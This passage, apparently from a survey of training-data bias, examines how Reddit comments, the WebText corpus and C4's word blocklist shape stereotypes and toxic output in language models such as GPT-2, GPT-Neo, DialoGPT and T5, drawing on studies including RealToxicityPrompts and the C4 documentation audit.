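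### Adding word frequency

The ranking ignored how often people used a word. "Tactician" appeared only 29 times in 2.8 million comments on r/TheRedPill, while "casual" appeared 6,773 times, yet their scores were almost equal. In a follow-up, Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, acknowledged that some of the biases they had found might be rare and unrepresentative. They replaced the bias score with a measure of salience:

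Salience(w) = [1 − (R(w) − 1) / (|V| − 1)] × Bias(w) / maximum bias

R(w) is the word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common word, and |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary. With the ranks from the earlier study, the part in square brackets is 0.97 for "casual" and 0.36 for "tactician".

The broad pattern remained. On r/TheRedPill, 26.3 percent of the clusters for women concerned relationships, mainly sexual ones, and 12.3 percent concerned clothes or appearance. For men, 15.8 percent concerned power and 10.5 percent warfare. On r/atheism, warfare, violence and crime together made up about 45 percent of the clusters for Islam, while almost half of those for Christianity were about religion.

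The researchers also retrained each subreddit's vectors four times, each time on a random half of the comments. On r/TheRedPill, the common labels had an average overlap of 0.83 with the original ones, where 1 is complete overlap. The associations therefore did not depend on a few comments or on chance in training.

### Quotation, denial and the choice of words

A stable association can still come from comments that reject a stereotype. If one user writes that Ostleyans are thieves and another replies that Ostleyans are not thieves, both comments put "Ostleyans" and "thieves" within the same four-word window. In the r/The_Donald vectors, for example, "lawful" and "unlawful" both fell under the label "crime and law" for Hispanic names.

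Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, provide a rough measure of how often Reddit comments that link a minority group with a stereotype endorse it. They searched Pushshift for short comments that combined a term for a minority group, a form of the verb "to be" and a stereotype about that group. Three annotators read the 11,873 comments and judged whether each one expressed the stereotype. They labelled 8,078, or 68 percent, as biased. The share was 87 percent for comments about Black people but only 52 percent for those about Jews. Some of the remaining comments quoted another person's prejudice to criticise it. The distinction is not always clear. When another annotator relabelled 100 comments, agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

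The words chosen to represent a group can also shape the result. In the r/atheism study, the list for Islam included titles of rulers and clerics ("emir", "sultan", "ayatollah" and "sheik"), while the list for Christianity included terms from doctrine ("baptism", "salvation" and "trinity"). Comments about foreign governments would therefore move the Islam vector closer to politics and war even if members described ordinary Muslims and Christians in the same way. Several clusters in the follow-up consisted of names from the news, including those of a prominent critic of Islam and a convicted kidnapper.

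Ferrer-Aran and colleagues accept much of this. They say that their findings are not conclusive evidence of stereotyping, that researchers must define the groups carefully, and that a person has to interpret the clusters in context. For example, the sentiment program rates "casual" as positive, but r/TheRedPill uses the word when discussing sleeping with as many women as possible. Reading words in context can therefore reveal hostility that the scores miss, as well as show that some associations that look hostile are not.

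### Fine-tuning a model on each community

Word vectors describe a corpus but do not show what a text generator would learn from it. To test this, Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of six datasets of 1.5 to 2.8 million pairs of posts and replies.

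Four of the six datasets came from Reddit: r/WallStreetBets (a forum about share trading), several cryptocurrency forums, comments from across Reddit that mentioned COVID-19, and r/NoNewNormal (a now-banned forum that opposed pandemic restrictions). The other two came from Ummah, a Muslim forum, and ChristianChat, a Christian one.

The researchers then gave each model 266 prompts, such as a request for its opinion of a group, and collected 50 replies to each. The prompts covered 15 groups defined by gender, race, sexuality, religion or wealth. They used one program to rate the sentiment of the replies from −1 to 1 and another, Detoxify, to rate their toxicity. The table shows the average sentiment for the three religious groups.

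| Model | Christian | Jewish | Muslim | Christian minus Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| WallStreetBets | −0.059 | 0.078 | −0.066 | 0.007 |
| COVID | 0.012 | −0.015 | −0.013 | 0.025 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.028 | −0.018 | 0.137 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.236 |

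Wald and Pfahler used the same original model and prompts throughout, so they attribute the differences between the fine-tuned models to the training data. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of unrelated models. Some results also fit the communities the data came from. The gap between Christians and Muslims nearly doubled after training on ChristianChat and shrank after training on Ummah. Training on NoNewNormal more than doubled the gap between Christians and Jews, from 0.064 to 0.147, which the researchers tentatively linked to antisemitic conspiracy theories.

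But fine-tuning on Reddit did not generally widen the gaps between groups. Fine-tuning on three of the four Reddit datasets almost eliminated the gap between Christians and Muslims. The gap between rich and poor people, 0.420 in the original model, was smaller in all six fine-tuned models, as was the gap between Asian and Black people. The general level of hostility did rise. Almost every reply from the WallStreetBets model contained abuse or discussed banning a user, whichever group the prompt named. Such uniform hostility leaves little room for differences between groups, so small gaps do not make the model fair.

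The automatic ratings also distort some comparisons. Replies often repeat words from the prompt, and the sentiment program counts "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive. Detoxify rates the word "gay" as highly toxic, which may explain why prompts about gay people produced the highest average toxicity in every model. Wald and Pfahler acknowledge both problems and note that fine-tuning may amplify a bias that came from the original training data and is absent from the new dataset. They trained only one model per dataset, so small differences could be due to chance. For example, they described NoNewNormal as the only model with an anti-Asian bias, but its average was −0.007 for Asian people, 0.000 for white people and −0.067 for Black people.

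### A chatbot trained on Reddit conversations

Barikeri and colleagues used their collection of biased comments to test DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on 147 million comment–reply pairs from Reddit. Its developers had removed offensive phrases from the data with a large blocklist.

The test uses perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. The researchers took a biased phrase from Reddit, replaced the minority group with a dominant one, and compared the perplexities of the two versions. They counted it as bias if the model consistently gave the stereotype a higher probability when it was about the minority group.

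The smallest version of DialoGPT, with 117 million parameters, showed a significant bias against Jews and Muslims compared with Christians. It showed no significant bias for gender, race or sexuality, and the small effects for race and sexuality were in the opposite direction to the stereotype. Barikeri and colleagues think the blocklist removed much of the racist and homophobic text because it was openly offensive, while religious stereotypes remained because people often express them without offensive words. This is plausible, but they had no version of DialoGPT trained on unfiltered data to compare it with. Perplexity also depends on how common each group's name is, and the test did not use neutral sentences to separate that effect from the stereotype.

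They then tried four methods of reducing the bias by further training. Two of them removed both religious biases. One of these, counterfactual augmentation, adds a copy of each biased phrase with the dominant group in place of the minority, so that the stereotype appears equally often with each group in the training data. The methods mostly left the model's conversational ability intact. But when the researchers applied them to race, gender and sexuality, where the model had no significant bias, they tended to create one in the opposite direction, such as a link between "criminal" and "Caucasian".

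The evidence about social media text is less direct for larger models. *OPT* (2022) reports that OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters, was more likely than two comparable models, Davinci and PaLM, to produce toxic text when continuing a prompt. Its developers suspected that unmoderated social media text in the pretraining corpus was the cause. They did not train a version without that text, and the three models differed in many other ways.

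### How far the results apply to Reddit

The four subreddits that Ferrer and colleagues studied contain about 26 million comments, less than half a percent of the Pushshift archive. They chose r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald partly because the press had described them as misogynistic or racist. The results show which associations the method can find in such subreddits, but not how common those associations are across Reddit.

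In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) trained word vectors on a broader sample of about 56 million sentences from Reddit posts and comments, and looked for gender, racial and religious bias. They aimed to remove the bias, so they did not compare its strength with that in hostile subreddits. They also point out that some stereotypes apply only to a combination of groups, such as African American women, and that comparing women with men would miss these stereotypes.

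The amount of hostile text that reaches a model also depends on how developers collect their data. VentureBeat reported that Reddit banned roughly 2,000 communities in June 2020. Reddit had also "quarantined" r/TheRedPill behind a warning page. Gehman and colleagues note that quarantined forums are still easy to scrape, while banned ones survive only in archived data. A developer who uses an old archive may train on communities that a new crawl would not find. Links shared on Reddit can also bring outside text into a corpus. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald.

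### Recent models of Reddit communities

Researchers now build models of particular communities, often to simulate their discussions. *RedditPersona* (2026) provides software that turns posts and comments from any set of subreddits into data for fine-tuning and testing. This could make it easier to repeat Wald and Pfahler's comparison on many ordinary communities.

However, a model may not imitate a community accurately. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, prompted language models to predict or fill in missing comments, and the generated comments expressed less joy and more anger than the real ones. These models had not been fine-tuned on the communities, but the result is a reason to compare generated comments with real ones before treating hostile output as evidence about the people who post there.

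Data collected to oppose abuse can also introduce it into a model. For *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), researchers trained models to answer toxic comments, using about 5,000 comment–reply pairs from five political subreddits and two collections of responses to hate speech. They warned that this data could expose a model to toxic or confrontational language, and used Perspective to measure each dataset's toxicity.

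## WebText and GPT-2: from toxic pages to toxic output

Reddit has shaped language models through its links as well as its comments. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues measured how much of WebText was toxic and how readily GPT-2 and similar language models produced toxic text. They also trained GPT-2 further on toxic or non-toxic pages, which provided evidence about whether toxic training text causes toxic output. Neither a corpus audit nor a model test can provide that evidence alone.

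### Pages chosen by Reddit votes

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they tried Common Crawl but found too much unintelligible text in it. They wanted pages that people had vetted, but checking a whole crawl by hand would have been very expensive. Instead, they collected pages whose Reddit links had at least 3 karma, a score based on users' up and down votes. They treated this as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny. The 45 million links went up to December 2017. After cleaning the text and removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, they had just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

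OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation for a later, similar corpus, describes Reddit's votes as decentralised curation. But the required score of 3 is low, and members of a hostile subreddit may vote for a page because it insults a group they dislike. OpenAI did exclude links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so other researchers built an open copy, OpenWebText, from Reddit links with a score of 3 or more. They removed non-English pages, near-duplicates and pages of fewer than 128 tokens, which left 38 gigabytes, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021). OpenWebText follows OpenAI's method but does not contain all the same pages. Gehman and colleagues estimated the overlap at about 29 percent, or at least 2.3 million documents.

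### Toxic pages and banned subreddits

Gehman and colleagues scored both corpora with Perspective. Using a toxicity threshold of 0.5, they found that 4.3 percent of WebText (roughly 340,000 documents) and 2.1 percent of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000) were toxic. The table also shows some of Perspective's other labels.

| Label | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Insult | 5.0% | 3.3% |
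| Profanity | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Threat | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Identity attack | 5.0% | 5.5% |

WebText had twice OpenWebText's share of toxic documents despite OpenAI's blocklist of subreddits. The two corpora cover different periods, so this does not prove that the blocklist had no effect. The order reverses for "identity attack", the label closest to hate speech, which is slightly more common in OpenWebText. More than twice as many OpenWebText documents count as identity attacks as count as toxic, which is odd because an attack on someone's identity would normally be toxic too. A threshold of 0.5 may not be equally strict for every label.

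The document scores are rough for another reason. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, while the average WebText document has about 5,000. If Gehman and colleagues submitted whole documents, Perspective would have missed abuse further down the page.

Gehman and colleagues traced the pages by matching their addresses with archived Reddit posts. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3 percent, came from links shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. WebText has no list of addresses, so the researchers could trace only the documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 63,000 of these came from links on such subreddits, including 40,000 from r/The_Donald and 4,000 from the banned r/WhiteRights. GPT-2's training data probably contains more such documents, because more than two thirds of WebText remained untraced.

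These figures count all pages that members linked to, which can include ordinary news stories. But on average, pages from banned and quarantined subreddits were substantially more toxic than the rest. One page shared on r/The_Donald scored 0.84 because it contained sexist and xenophobic insults about Melania Trump. Its writer seems to have listed them to accuse the left of tolerating misogyny against conservative women. As with the Reddit comments that deny a stereotype, the score does not distinguish an insult from a complaint about one.

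Unreliable news sites were another source. Of the traced WebText documents from news sites with a reliability rating, at least 12 percent (272,000) came from sites with low or mixed reliability. In OpenWebText, less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents (the correlation between reliability and toxic share was −0.35).

### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from OpenWebText, to test models for toxic output. They scored each sentence in the corpus for toxicity from 0 to 1 and took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens. When scored without the second half of the sentence, 21,744 prompts scored as toxic and 77,272 did not.

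Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored each continuation without the prompt. If s₁ to s₂₅ are the scores for one prompt, the two main measures are:

Expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(s₁, …, s₂₅)

Toxicity probability = share of prompts with max(s₁, …, s₂₅) ≥ 0.5

Suppose a model receives two prompts, and its worst continuations score 0.9 and 0.3. Its expected maximum toxicity is 0.6. Its toxicity probability is 0.5, because one of the two prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Both measures depend only on the worst of each prompt's 25 continuations.

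At least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must be the openings of toxic sentences, because about 50,000 of the sampled sentences were toxic as a whole but only 21,744 had a toxic first half. Many people would finish the prompt "So, I'm starting to think she's full" with a swearword, and a model that has learned the frequencies of its corpus will sometimes do the same.

### What the models wrote

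Gehman and colleagues tested five models, counting two settings of CTRL separately. GPT-1 was trained on about 7,000 books. The researchers used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion and was trained on Common Crawl, an expanded WebText, books and Wikipedia. CTRL, a Salesforce model with 1.63 billion parameters, was set to write either like linked web pages or like Wikipedia.

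| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web setting | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

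These results are for base models from 2018 to 2020, which had none of the safety training that current chatbots receive. Model size made little difference to the scores. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested, but it scored almost the same. This may be partly because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that almost half of GPT-2's output was toxic. If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

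1 − (1 − p)²⁵

Setting this to 0.48 gives p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25), or about 2.6 percent per try.

Some prompts are more likely than others to lead to toxic text, so the average rate is higher than that. In the most extreme case, 48 percent of prompts would always lead to toxic text and the others never would. The toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but 48 percent of all continuations would be toxic. Results for GPT-3 suggest that the true rate is much closer to the low figure. Its toxicity probability of 0.50 would correspond to 2.7 percent per try if all prompts were equally likely to lead to toxic text. In the HELM benchmark, which used non-toxic prompts from the same collection, 3.4 percent of GPT-3's single continuations were toxic, or 2.7 percent after Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them. This is only an approximate check, because HELM used fewer prompts and a slightly different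 scoring method.

The models also produced toxic text without any prompt. Within 100 tries, each model's worst passage scored above 0.5 on average, and most models passed 0.9 within 1,000 tries. GPT-1 reached high scores soonest. In a sample of 100,000 sentences from its book corpus, 9.1 percent were toxic, including part of a scene in which one character screams insults at another, so a corpus can be toxic without any text from social media. The 9.1 percent isn't directly comparable with the rates for WebText, which are for whole documents.

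### Training GPT-2 on toxic or non-toxic pages

The similarity between corpus and output could have other explanations, since the models differ in size, design and training data. Gehman and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly by changing it for a single model. They took about 150,000 of the most toxic documents in OpenWebText (the top 2 percent) and the same number of the least toxic. The two sets had average toxicity scores of 0.59 and 0.02, respectively, and neither included documents used to create the prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-2 further on each set, using the same settings.

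| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After further training on toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| After further training on non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Without a prompt, every try starts from the same point, so the formula for 25 tries fits well. The original model's 0.33 corresponds to about 1.6 percent of passages being toxic. Training on toxic documents raised this to about 10 percent, and training on non-toxic ones lowered it to about 0.4 percent. Even the model trained on toxic documents wrote mostly harmless passages, probably because a toxic page also contains many harmless sentences.

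This is strong evidence that a model's training text affects how toxic its output is. Both versions started from the same model, received the same amount of further training, and remained about as good as the original at predicting ordinary web text. But the two sets of documents probably differed in topic and style as well as toxicity. Perspective both selected the documents and scored the output, so the measured difference also reflects any quirks in how Perspective scores text.

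The experiment does not measure how much of the original model's toxicity came from the toxic 4.3 percent of WebText. The further training used only extreme documents and came last, when it could have an outsized effect. Measuring that contribution requires training models from scratch with different amounts of toxic text.

After further training on clean documents, GPT-2 still produced at least one toxic continuation for 59 percent of toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some toxic text earlier, or that such text stands out and is harder to unlearn.

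The researchers also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic without retraining it. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs during generation reduced the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, which means much of the toxicity did not depend on the listed words. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, achieved 0.17, apparently better than the 0.23 from further training on non-toxic documents. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers generated only ten per prompt rather than 25. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, 17 percent over ten continuations would become about 37 percent over 25, so PPLM's lower score may come partly from generating fewer continuations.

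### Why the Wikipedia setting was also toxic

CTRL's Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the other models when generating text without a prompt. But with non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.44, close to GPT-2's 0.48. Gehman and colleagues wrote that this was surprising because the model had been trained only on Wikipedia. If it was, a fairly clean corpus would offer little protection against a bad prompt.

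But CTRL learned from much more than Wikipedia. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a single model trained on 140 gigabytes of text, including OpenWebText, posts from 45 subreddits, product reviews, news and books. Each training passage began with a code for its source. A user can supply the Wikipedia code to make the model write like Wikipedia, but this does not remove what it learned from other sources.

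This suggests a simpler explanation for the result. Without a prompt, the code alone guides the model's output, so it has a strong effect. A prompt from RealToxicityPrompts also guides the output, often toward a kind of web page that looks nothing like an encyclopedia. CTRL had learned from OpenWebText how such sentences tend to end. Its training data may even have included some of the exact sentences, since the prompts came from the same corpus.

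The result therefore supports Gehman and colleagues' view that prompts strongly affect toxicity, but it provides little evidence about the effect of clean training data. A fair test of that effect would need a model trained only on Wikipedia.

### Toxic text is not always abuse of a group

A high toxicity score on this test does not show that a model is hostile to any particular group, because many toxic continuations were just sexual or crude. For example, when a prompt described how male mussels reproduce, GPT-2 added a garbled passage about anatomy that scored 0.74 but insulted no one.

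Gehman and colleagues briefly examined words for groups of people. GPT-2 was more likely to mention women, gay people or Black people if the prompt did (a correlation of 0.13). The correlation was weaker for men, straight people and white people (0.08). Both figures cover mentions, not abuse, and each word list had only three words. Measuring bias against people from Ostley would require otherwise identical prompts about different towns, which RealToxicityPrompts does not provide.

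The 20-token limit leaves out anything a model might write later, such as a condemnation of an insult it has just quoted. Relying on one classifier also affected which prompts counted as toxic. "Are you developing an IoT product" and the start of a sentence about arthropods first counted as toxic, with scores of 0.78 and 0.84, but Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in 2023 and got 0.02 and 0.11.

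### RealToxicityPrompts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the collection widely. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls it a cornerstone benchmark for research on toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) both test ways to make models less toxic. The first cleans the training text itself and reports expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability for newer base models. Its detoxified model also produced shorter continuations, which leave less room for toxic text, so part of any improvement could come from length.

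*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses about 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues had flagged a similar number, 1,225, because each of their five original models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Prompts chosen this way are useful for comparing methods on hard cases, but they exaggerate how often a model would be toxic in normal use.

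Chat models score much lower for toxicity than the base models of 2020. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 of the prompts to five chat models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Depending on the model, 0.5 to 5.9 percent of responses to toxic prompts were toxic, as were 0 to 1.9 percent of responses to non-toxic prompts. HELM's original figures for GPT-3 were 10.5 and 3.4 percent. The comparison is loose because the tests used different selections of prompts and versions of Perspective.

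These low rates depended on the task. When Gugg and colleagues asked the models to summarise the toxic prompts, the share of toxic outputs rose to between 18 and 24 percent for four of the five models, while Llama 2's fell from 5.9 to 3.6 percent. The increase does not necessarily mean that the models became more hostile, because a faithful summary of an insult may have to repeat it. Still, a low toxicity rate when continuing sentences does not guarantee a low rate on other tasks.

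The choice of classifier also mattered. Gugg and colleagues ran four classifiers on the same responses to RealToxicityPrompts and measured how much they agreed beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Perspective and a classifier built for implicit hate speech agreed most, at 0.33. No other pair exceeded 0.08, partly because some of the classifiers are meant to detect different things, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request.

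*TriEval* (2026) criticizes RealToxicityPrompts for measuring only toxicity, covering old models and depending on an outside service that can change. It uses a language model as the judge instead. Other papers still use both the old models and the old classifier. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, tested one detoxification method on the smallest GPT-2 and used Perspective to score the results. It lists this reliance on Perspective among its limitations, as a possible source of bias.

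Once Perspective closes, researchers can still use the prompts with another classifier, but they will not be able to compare the results directly with GPT-2's 0.48.

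## C4: what a word blocklist removes, and whose text goes with it

OpenAI avoided Common Crawl for GPT-2 because so much of its text was unintelligible. In 2019, researchers at Google used a short set of rules to clean one Common Crawl archive, producing the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which they used to train the language model T5. One of the rules drops every page that contains a word from a blocklist. This removes a lot of pornography, but also health advice, legal discussion and a large share of the pages in minority dialects. It doesn't remove hostile text that contains none of the listed words.

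### Hate speech and pornography in the raw crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, examined the kind of raw material that such rules have to clean. They sampled 1 percent of the files in a Common Crawl archive from late 2020, which gave them 5.8 million pages after they filtered by language. They searched these for hate speech with three methods:

- DELIMIT, a neural network trained on posts from Twitter and Reddit.
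- HateSonar, an older type of classifier that relies on word counts, trained on text from Twitter and web forums.
- A list of hateful words and phrases. A page counted only if it had at least three matches.

For sexual content they had only a word list. They also ranked the pages by quality, using a common method in which a language model trained on a clean source such as Wikipedia computes each page's perplexity. Pages with low perplexity resemble the clean source and count as high quality.

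| Method | All pages | Highest-quality third | Lowest-quality third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| Hate speech, HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Hate speech, three or more listed terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Sexual content, three or more listed terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |

The three totals for hate speech look similar, but the methods often flagged different pages. The share of the sample flagged by at least one method would be 6.4 percent if the methods overlapped as much as possible and 15.6 percent if they never overlapped. The word list mostly caught racial slurs, while HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano had no human labels for the pages, so they could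 not tell which method made the fewest mistakes. The word list's total also depends on the chosen cut-off of three matches. With a cut-off of one, 17.8 percent of pages would count as hate speech, and with ten, 1.2 percent.

The quality ranking separated out much of the pornography. Pages with at least three sexual terms were about seven times as common in the lowest third as in the highest. The ranking did little to separate out hate speech, which DELIMIT detected slightly more often in the highest third than in the lowest.

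A later count of hate speech was far lower. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, judge a million Common Crawl pages by their intent. They found that 0.2 percent promoted hate or violence and another 1.2 percent discussed or reported it. The two studies used different archives, but most of the gap probably comes from what they counted, since a news report about a racist attack may well contain three listed terms without promoting hate.

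### How one word removes a page

C4's developers described their filtering rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They removed very short lines, and they discarded whole pages that had fewer than five sentences, placeholder text, or a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of computer code. They also discarded any page that contained even one word from the publicly available "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". They thought offensive language, placeholder text and code were all unlikely to help with the tasks they had in mind.

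*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the blocklist was originally written to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false match removes a whole page from C4, while in autocomplete it would hide only one suggestion. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, one of which many Black speakers use casually among themselves.

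Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the blocklist step, so anyone can compare the two.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Removed | 30 million (7.6%) | 42 billion (21%) |

The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. Long pages are more likely to be removed because a single match deletes the whole page, including, on a forum, replies from users who didn't swear. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, and words are independent, a page of 400 words has a 3.9 percent chance of removal and a page of 1,400 words has a 13 percent chance.

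### A health page and a polite essay

Four invented pages about Ostley show the kinds of error that a blocklist makes.

| Invented page | Listed word? | Hostile to Ostleyans? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Ostley clinic explains when couples can have sex again after a birth | Yes | No | Removed |
| A forum user attacks Ostleyans with a slur that is on the list | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| A resident quotes the same slur in a complaint about harassment | Yes | No | Removed |
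| An essay argues, in courteous language, that Ostleyans are dishonest by nature | No | Yes | Kept |

The blocklist classifies only the forum post correctly. It removes one of the two hostile pages and both harmless ones, so the hostile share of the pages about Ostley rises from 50 to 100 percent. An example with four pages is extreme, but the hostile share rises whenever the list removes a larger proportion of the harmless pages about a group than of the hostile ones. A model learns to predict text about Ostley from the pages that remain, so filtering can make a corpus cleaner overall while making its portrayal of one group more hostile.

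### What the removed pages contained

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages that the blocklist had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, while others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. This does not show that the other 69 percent of pages were harmless, because the researchers labelled whole clusters and did not judge every page.

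The researchers then calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between removal and mentions of 22 identity terms. Terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") were most strongly associated with removal, and terms for race and ethnicity less so. Pornography explains much of this, since pornographic sites often use the same words as categories. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled removals were therefore defensible, but a large minority of the pages were ordinary text about gay people that would counterbalance the pornography and abuse.

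The blocklist affected how T5 breaks up words. T5's developers built its vocabulary from the filtered corpus, which did not contain the word "sex", so the model processes that word as two fragments, "s" and "ex".

### Whose English the list removed

To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely category using a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The model estimates how closely a text resembles the English typical of different groups.

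| Category | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The gap is large, but the categories are rough. The dialect model relies on vocabulary and was built from tweets, which differ a lot from web pages. A blocklisted word that is common in African American English may also help put a page in that category, which would inflate the category's removal rate.

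After filtering, only 0.07 percent of C4's pages, or about 256,000 of 365 million, were in African American English. The blocklist accounts for a fairly small part of this scarcity. If those pages were the 58 percent in the dialect that survived the blocklist, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, which is still only 0.11 percent of the larger corpus. Most of the scarcity therefore comes from what people publish on web pages, what Common Crawl collects, or C4's other rules.

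### Skewed associations that remain in C4

A blocklist can't remove an association expressed in ordinary words. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5, on 294,000 questions that each compared people of two ethnicities. One asked whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was a bad driver, without giving any information that could settle it. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model most often linked with positive answers, and "Arab" was among those most often linked with negative ones.

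Dodge and colleagues found a similar difference in C4. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab", and 73.2 percent of those words were positive for "Jewish" compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in articles from The New York Times and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera. Reports about wars could lower the figure for "Arab" even if no writer was hostile. The researchers caution that they did not show that the corpus caused the model's answers, which would require training another model on text without the gap.

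### Models trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on versions of C4 with different amounts of toxic text, but left the blocklist in place. They scored every page with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained for the same number of steps. The table gives each model's toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, which is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

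| Highest score allowed | Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

This is good evidence that toxic text in a corpus causes toxic output, and it avoids a weakness of the GPT-2 experiment, in which Gehman and colleagues added the extreme documents at the end of training. But even the mildest filter removed many pages that Perspective scored as probably harmless, since only 0.6 percent of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more.

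With the strictest filter, the model predicted C4 text about as poorly as one with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Some of this decline may be due to the smaller variety of text. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering reduced its accuracy more on sentences about women. Accuracy also fell more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans, with the largest drop for Hispanic Americans.

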